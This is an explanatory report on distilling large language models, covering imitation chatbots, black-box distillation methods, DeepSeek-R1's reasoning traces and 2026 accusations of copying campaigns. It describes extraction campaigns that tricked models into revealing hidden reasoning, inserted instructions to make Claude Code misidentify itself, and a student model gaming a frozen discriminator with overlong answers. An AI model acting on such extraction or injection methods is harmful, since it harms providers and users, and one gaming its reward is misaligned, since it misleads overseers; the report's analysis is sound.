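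*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* measured how closely the copies matched ChatGPT's style, to explain why raters had been so impressed by them. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the copy trained on the most data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for that copy. In one example, ChatGPT and a copy both explained the difference between two reinforcement-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right, but the copy's was completely wrong, which a rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed.

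Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, so it couldn't supply much of the knowledge LLaMA lacked. Imitation could even do harm, because training a student on the teacher's answer about who sang a song, when the student doesn't know, may teach it to name singers confidently even when it doesn't know the answer. Switching to a larger LLaMA model improved the scores much more than adding imitation data did.

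The paper's title is broader than its evidence. The researchers tested models of at most 13 billion parameters, trained them only by supervised fine-tuning and used simple methods to collect data. They acknowledged the last two limits and that some test questions may have been in ChatGPT's training data. They also pointed out that a developer with an equally good base model could easily imitate a rival chatbot's behaviour. Their result is best read as a measurement of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT in 2023.

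### What later work changed

Base models improved quickly. The students in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) nearly matched their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on ordinary chat before any copying began. A judge model scored the students 44.0 to 50.0 and the teacher 51.7. The students came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the largest was about the size of Vicuna.

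A strong student needs very little data for a narrow task. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. After 16 Czech sentences with their English translations, plain imitation raised the student's BLEU score (here on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.105 to 0.245, compared with the teacher's 0.313. Sixteen sentences are too few to teach a model Czech, so the student must already have been able to translate it and learned mainly what kind of answer to give. This fits the 2023 view of fine-tuning, though the newer student had much more knowledge to draw on. The remaining gap to the teacher was larger in translation than in summarising, which needs less outside knowledge.

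The choice of data also matters. In the 2023 study, 6,000 targeted questions produced an improvement that nearly 90,000 broad examples did not. Krishna's team got better copies from the same number of queries by choosing queries on which versions of the target agreed. Developers also began to collect richer answers, especially reasoning traces, which give the student the steps as well as the final answer.

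### Correcting the student without probabilities

Even with better data, plain imitation never gives the student model a signal about which of its own behaviors to avoid. On-policy distillation provides this signal but requires the teacher's output probabilities. Several newer methods get a similar signal from text.

LoRD, a method from Liang and colleagues, has the student write two answers to each prompt. It also trains the student towards the teacher's answer and checks how this changes the probability of each of the student's own answers. If the first becomes 40% more likely and the second 10% less likely, the first is probably closer to what the teacher would write, so the next update favours it. If neither is good enough to learn from, LoRD uses the teacher's answer instead. With 64 queries, the student's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning rose from 62.2% to 76.0% with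 plain imitation and 78.5% with LoRD, compared with 82.8% for the teacher. On easier tasks such as summarising, LoRD did no better than plain imitation.

Ye and colleagues instead train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Their method is generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. The discriminator gives each answer a score D, and its loss is

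L = −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13. The student meanwhile writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. As the student improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

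The student and the discriminator have to improve together. When the researchers trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. Skipping the discriminator's initial training removed nearly all the benefit, because its scores were then too uninformative to guide the student.

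Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, get rid of the discriminator. Before training, they collect one answer from the student to each prompt and pair it with the teacher's. They assume that the teacher's answer is better. After a short round of plain imitation, they train the student on these pairs with a method called direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

L = −log σ(β·log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − β·log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)))

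Here y⁺ is the teacher's answer and y⁻ is the student's original answer. p₀ is the probability the student gave an answer at the start of this stage, p is the probability it gives that answer now, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. At the start, each ratio is 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β set to 1, the loss falls to 0.06 if the teacher's answer becomes four times as likely and the student's original answer becomes a quarter as likely. Plain imitation would reward only the increase in the probability of the teacher's answer.

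The rejected answers work best when they come from the student. Using another model's answers lowered one student's score from 49.2 to 48.0, and deliberately bad answers lowered it to 47.7, probably because they showed mistakes the student wouldn't have made. Replacing the student's original answers with fresh ones during training also made the results worse. By then the student had improved, and its answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. Chen and colleagues expect the same problem with students of around 72 billion parameters or more, which may sometimes answer better than the teacher.

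Both teams used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and GPT-4o as the judge. The judge wrote its own reference answer to each prompt and then marked both, so a score of 50 means the student did as well as GPT-4o. These are the results on 500 prompts from real chatbot users:

| Student | Before | Plain imitation | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
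| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Two of these scores are above the teacher's 51.7, but they don't show that a small student matched GPT-5-Chat in ability. As with Vicuna, a language model scored ordinary chat answers, and fewer than eight points separate the weakest untrained student from the teacher. The judge also had to consider the level of detail, so longer answers may have helped the 14-billion-parameter student's score. Its answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 322 before training and 329 for the teacher. Neither paper includes the kind of factual and programming tests that revealed the weaknesses of the 2023 imitation models.

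The comparison between training methods is more convincing. On a separate set of prompts, plain imitation lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. The plain imitator's answers shared more short phrases with the teacher's but scored lower, which suggests that it had learned the teacher's wording at the expense of quality. Human judges preferred GAD's answers to the plain imitator's in most comparisons.

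SODA's main advantage over GAD is faster training. The 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours to train with SODA and 40 with GAD on the same eight graphics processors. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, but by only 0.9 points on average, and Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning GAD.

*TAD* (2026) applies the discriminator idea beyond chatbots, training robots from recordings of a teacher's movements. But a discriminator can reward anything that makes an answer look like the teacher's, including its tone and layout. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to reward substance more directly. It compares the teacher's and student's answers to each prompt and turns the differences into a list of criteria. A checking model then scores the student's new attempts against the list, with no label showing who wrote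 them. The paper reports that these scores track whether an answer is correct, while the teacher's probabilities do not. If that holds more widely, returning only text may hinder imitation less than it seems to.

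## DeepSeek-R1 and training on reasoning traces

The imitation chatbots of 2023 learned mostly from finished answers. A reasoning trace also includes the working behind the answer, which gives a student model much more to learn from. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so an answer alone carries at most about 10 bits of information. The worked mathematics solutions that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its student models averaged about 6,100 tokens, and a model trained on them gets a correction at every step instead of only at the final answer.

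Each step is also easier to learn than the whole problem. To multiply 47 by 36 without a trace, a student has to produce 1,692 directly from the question. A trace breaks this into 47 × 30 = 1,410, 47 × 6 = 282 and 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. The student is probably close to being able to do each of these already, and the same procedure works for other numbers. On a new problem, the student writes out the steps again, and each one becomes input for the next.

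Long traces also contain checks and corrections. In one example from *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a student's trace includes a check that 24 minutes is 0.4 hours, done by dividing 24 by 60. To measure how much the working matters, the researchers sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality, from bare outlines to detailed solutions with frequent checks, and trained a model on each level. Training on the best solutions led to AIME scores about 15 percentage points higher than training on the outlines.

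### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek got its traces from reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), released in January 2025 and later expanded, begins with an experiment called R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and had it write 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt received a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, as Science News explains in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The researchers also rewarded the model for separating its working from its answer, but they did not reward individual steps.

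The training method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

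Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" became much more frequent after step 8,000, but the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about the same point, which may explain part of that change.

R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature* that September, give the scores after each stage:

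| Stage of R1's training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% |
| Further reinforcement learning, partly on general requests | 79.8% |

The step from 74.0% to 78.1% was itself a distillation. DeepSeek had the 74.0% model write several solutions to each problem, kept the correct, readable ones, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on them. The new model slightly outscored the one that wrote the solutions, perhaps because the selection removed so many mistakes. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

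Others have alleged that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add any in the final phase of V3-Base's pretraining, but that its web crawl picked up pages containing many of them.

### Students trained on R1's traces

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 samples, without using reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning traces, mostly for mathematics and programming. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and some of these came from the training data for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. The samples totaled about 4.3 billion tokens.

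| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
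| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics but was far behind it in science and programming. Its base model was a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so training on the traces had more existing ability to build on in that subject. The 32-billion-parameter student scored within two points of the 74.0% achieved by the model that generated its reasoning traces.

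DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student, and also scored lower on the other three tests. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher.

Reinforcement learning had worked even less well on some smaller models. In early trials on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers grew longer but became repetitive, and AIME scores hardly improved. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics did better, reaching 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary chat version, so size is not the only obstacle. *LIMR* (2025), by contrast, reports that reinforcement learning on 1,389 well-chosen problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523, and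 that the method can work particularly well for smaller models with limited data.

### A thousand traces or a million

Other researchers soon found that a strong base model needed far fewer than 800,000 samples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini for 59,000 questions and selected 1,000. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, then sampled across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Ye and colleagues chose 817 problems from tens of millions and used solutions written by both people and models, including R1. By contrast, for *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1.2 million examples to train a smaller student model.

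| Training set | Examples | Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5 32B | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| s1, Gemini's traces | 1,000 | Qwen2.5 32B | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| s1, R1's traces | 1,000 | Qwen2.5 32B | 26.7 | 56.7 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.0 | 69.0 |

The first three rows use the same starting model, but its score before training differs by ten points. Ye and colleagues averaged scores over 16 answers per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues generally scored only one. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Small differences between these sets therefore mean little.

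Selection mattered more than quantity for s1. Training on a thousand examples picked at random gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, a difference from the chosen thousand that was well within the margin of error, and took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. Muennighoff and colleagues also raised the score to 56.7% without more training, by adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to end its reasoning. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added word it counted again and found three.

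AIME 2025 is a cleaner comparison because its problems were newer. The student trained on 1,000 of R1's traces scored 50.0%, and DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 samples, scored 49.6%. A student trained on Gemini's traces for the same questions scored only 26.7%, so the choice of teacher made a much larger difference than it had on AIME 2024.

As with the 16 Czech sentences, training on so few examples can work only if the student model already has most of the abilities it needs. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older Qwen model of the same size and design on the same 817 examples. The older model scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer one, whose pretraining data included better mathematics and code.

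Smaller students seem to need many more traces. Bespoke-Stratos, an early set of 17,000 traces, produced a 32-billion-parameter student that scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, but a 7-billion-parameter student trained on it scored 14.3%, about the same as a model of that size without this training. Guha and colleagues raised the smaller model's score to 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. They also improved their methods between versions, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain the gains. Their final student averaged 55.3 across 12 tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's student of the same size.

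Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes a good training set. Collecting up to 16 answers to the same question helped, so a developer can enlarge a set without finding new questions. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scored lower on the tests. None of the methods they tried for removing bad answers helped significantly. This is consistent with the results of s1, where an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. Student models apparently learn how to work through a problem even from traces with wrong final answers.

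Students trained on reasoning traces don't seem to learn many facts. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, the OpenThoughts student scored 10.2%, while the model it started from scored 12.7%. Gudibande and colleagues had found the same weakness in imitation chatbots two years earlier.

### Examples from OpenAI's o1

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at Shanghai Jiao Tong University to distill a reasoning model before R1 appeared. OpenAI showed users only a summary of its o1 models' reasoning, which also makes copying harder, so the researchers prompted the models to write longer solutions and worked from those. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of samples. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview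 and 21 for o1-mini.

The paper's subtitle mentions "surpassing" o1-preview, but the student model solved just one more problem than o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) adds that the result doesn't show a student beating its teacher, because the teacher was o1-mini, which also beats o1-preview.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether training on mathematical traces would change a model's behaviour in other subjects. They selected about 5,000 of the collected answers that contained reflection and self-correction, and translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini. They then fine-tuned a general Qwen chatbot with 72 billion parameters on 10,750 examples in the two languages. The new habits carried over to other subjects. The model's scores on two sets of open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2, and it became better at resisting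 false premises. But it didn't become more knowledgeable, and its accuracy on a test of general facts in Chinese fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. Its average safety score also fell, from 94.3% to 93.0%.

A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), uses this dataset to show how a model's answers become reusable data. A developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then train on it repeatedly. Huang and colleagues cautioned that a distilled model's abilities are limited by its teacher's, and that researchers who rely on distillation may stop developing new methods.

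### A start for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can take a student model past its teacher's limits, and fine-tuning on the teacher's traces first can make it much more efficient. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts. Only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will include a correct one, and the other groups provide no signal. If fine-tuning on traces raises the success rate to one in five, 97% of groups will include a correct attempt.

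But the teacher's traces can't replace the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, which depends on finding which of the student's likely outputs lead to right answers. Those outputs change as the student improves, so the developer has to keep generating and checking new attempts. This requires computing power and problems with answers that a program can verify, and a set of copied traces includes neither.

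Reinforcement learning often adds a lot even after fine-tuning on good traces. In DeepSeek's own pipeline, it raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0% after the first round of fine-tuning. AceReason was made by training DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student with reinforcement learning on 57,000 examples. It averaged 52.9 in Guha and colleagues' tests, ten points more than the original student. The OpenThoughts student averaged 55.3 using traces alone, so when a student has been trained on weak traces, better traces can improve it as much as reinforcement learning does.

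### How much distillation adds to open models

Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since R1, which makes the contribution of copied traces harder to judge. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputed the technology analyst Ben Thompson's claim that distillation was taking place during reinforcement learning and becoming more important. Lambert argued that Chinese laboratories couldn't afford to use the strongest American models as teachers at that stage, and that using them to grade attempts wouldn't help much. Anthropic had said that DeepSeek and others used its models in this kind of process, but Lambert thought there were too few samples to have had a substantial effect.

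According to Lambert, distillation matters mainly in the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The datasets for this stage have contained on the order of a million prompts, each with a high-quality answer, and good prompts are now often harder to get than answers. Traces from a leading model are most useful when a developer enters a new field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. Even there, the developer has to generate and filter more data and then do extensive reinforcement learning.

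Lambert also doubts that access to the best model is decisive. Developers of open training sets have struggled to make use of the strongest teachers, and a smaller teacher often works better, as QwQ did for OpenThoughts. Lambert also thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, though it could help their successors.

Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important to a model's final performance because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of it. This is an expert's judgement, and Lambert doesn't estimate how many points distillation adds. To measure that, a developer would have to run the full training process twice on the same base model, once with the teacher's traces and once without. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment came close, but it compared traces alone with reinforcement learning alone,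 and developers now normally use both.

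## The copying campaigns reported in 2026

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models, though Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. OpenAI specifically believed that DeepSeek had tricked its models into revealing their hidden reasoning traces, according to Lambert's February 2026 article in Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

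OpenAI gave more detail on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, and that the employees had written code to collect the answers automatically. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and said that distillation on its platform came largely from China and occasionally from Russia. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment.

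Google published its own findings the same day, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Gemini normally shows users a summary of its reasoning. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make it write out the full reasoning, partly by telling it to think in the same language as the user. The range of questions suggested to Google that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning traces, so the attempt is not known to have succeeded.

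American witnesses have sometimes overstated what Google reported. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) listed Google among three companies that had detected distillation by Chinese firms, and Mahmood (2026), testifying to the House committee, also counted it among the accusers. But in its account of model extraction, Google attributed the attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any company or country.

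### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic was the first to publish numbers for individual companies. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax makes models including M2. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

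In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* and got no immediate reply from Alibaba.

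The table gives Anthropic's counts. Alibaba's targets come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the queries sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
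| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

In agentic work, a model carries out a task over many steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A record of Claude fixing a bug shows which files it opened, which commands it ran and what it did when a test failed. A student model can learn programming from such records in the same way that it can learn mathematics from reasoning traces.

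DeepSeek's queries were fewer but more varied. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Others asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train a model to steer away from censored subjects. A third kind gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. The reconstruction may differ from Claude's actual reasoning, but it can still be useful training material, as the flawed traces in s1 were.

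Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from commercial resellers, who spread requests over large pools of accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated customers. This made the copying hard to spot. In Alibaba's alleged campaign, which lasted 45 days, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so an average account might have looked ordinary by itself.

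### Linking the accounts to the companies

To identify the companies, Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also matched the company's public product plans. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic also says other companies had seen some of the same users on their platforms.

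Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims because it did not publish the underlying records. SCSP labels the counts as allegations from the provider. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its February announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. But its claim about DeepSeek has some support from OpenAI, which had separately traced accounts to DeepSeek employees.

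Even if the attributions are right, showing who sent the queries is easier than showing why. Engineers at an AI company may want Claude to write code for them. In September, three US government agencies said that MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That would still break the regional restrictions, but it wouldn't be distillation. The queries could nonetheless look much like an attempt to collect "agentic coding" data.

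Anthropic answers this objection mainly by pointing to repetition. It describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, which ordinary programming wouldn't produce. But Anthropic doesn't say what share of the 13 million MiniMax exchanges fitted this pattern, and separating a laboratory's queries from a reseller's other traffic takes judgement.

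Another difficulty is that Anthropic doesn't define "exchange." An agent may send dozens of requests during one job. If a typical job took 30 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would amount to about 430,000 jobs. The counts could also be too low, since Anthropic sees only its own traffic and can count only what it detects.

### The September advisory

The US government took up the accusations on 23 April, when White House adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo that blamed mainly Chinese actors for "industrial-scale" campaigns. He argued that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

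The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The advisory names six Chinese developers and advises American companies on how to detect distillers and alter the answers distillers receive. The details about Z.AI in the table come partly from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

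| Company | When | Models queried | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding, customer service, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and coding in M2 |
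| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 series | Coding and agentic work in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies say that the six companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", and they call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, not a supplement to it. They also say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. This is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them, and SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

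The entry on Alibaba covers a different period from Anthropic's letter, so the two accusations don't confirm each other. According to the agencies, MiniMax inserted instructions into its inputs to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. They don't give release dates, and several came out too late to have been used. The next table lists ten of the twelve alongside DeepSeek's own releases.

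| Period | American models on the list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (December 2024) |
| January 2025 | none | R1 |
| February to June 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated V3 (March), updated R1 (May) |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.1 (August), V3.2-Exp (September) |

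The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI has not used. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which date from April 2025.

Of the ten models in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed when DeepSeek released the first V3 and R1, and neither is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, which wrote reasoning traces and was available in time, isn't among the models listed for DeepSeek. The agencies therefore identify no plausible source of reasoning traces for the original R1. The list may be incomplete, so DeepSeek could still have copied o1, but the advisory doesn't support that accusation.

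The list fits DeepSeek's later models better. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), some developers claimed that the updated R1 had learned from Gemini. The Gemini 2.5 previews came out before that update. "R1 and V3" may cover every version DeepSeek released under those names. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit, because it came out at the end of September 2025, well after the period the agencies give.

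Some other entries have similar problems. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models M2 supposedly learned from, though a later version of M2 could have learned from Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, so learning from it wouldn't have required unauthorised access.

The claim about Kimi K3 is harder to judge. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, but they give neither an amount nor a date. Lambert believed that Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3. Freifeld reported that the US Commerce Department restricted Fable on 12 June and that Anthropic then switched it off worldwide. This must have shortened the time available for copying, but a developer can add fine-tuning data late in a project, so a short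 period doesn't rule out the claim.

The agencies also criticize DeepSeek's claim that V3 cost $5.6 million to train, because that figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek stated in its technical report on V3 that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The agencies do not estimate what the distilled data cost.

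These mismatches weaken the evidence linking particular queries to particular products, but they are no reason to think that the companies never queried the models. The mismatches may have arisen because the agencies listed every model a company had used over a long period, then attached the list to that company's best-known releases.

### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry responded on 9 September, the state-run *Global Times* reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). A ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson also accused Washington of trying to suppress competition and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. An embassy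 spokesman, Liu Chang, also dismissed the allegations. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The companies have not commented on the traffic, so there is little to compare with the Americans' account of it. DeepSeek has addressed the origin of V3's data, saying that its web crawl picked up pages containing OpenAI's outputs. The company's paper describes using external data to improve R1, which Mahmood treats as support for the accusation. But "external data" can mean many things, and using it doesn't imply secretly querying a competitor's model.

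The ministry's charge of a double standard has some basis. In July it said that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But the makers of those models permit developers to download the parameters. American officials object mainly to false accounts and broken terms of use, and the ministry's reply about distillation as a technique doesn't address those objections. SCSP also distinguishes authorised from unauthorised distillation.

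The two governments had already discussed the issue in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft, according to the Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

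### What Chinese documents show

The same Reuters investigation, published on 17 November, includes evidence from sources other than American AI companies: more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents show distillation spreading from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers collect answers, code and solutions from American models. Companies have built software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the material for training smaller Chinese models.

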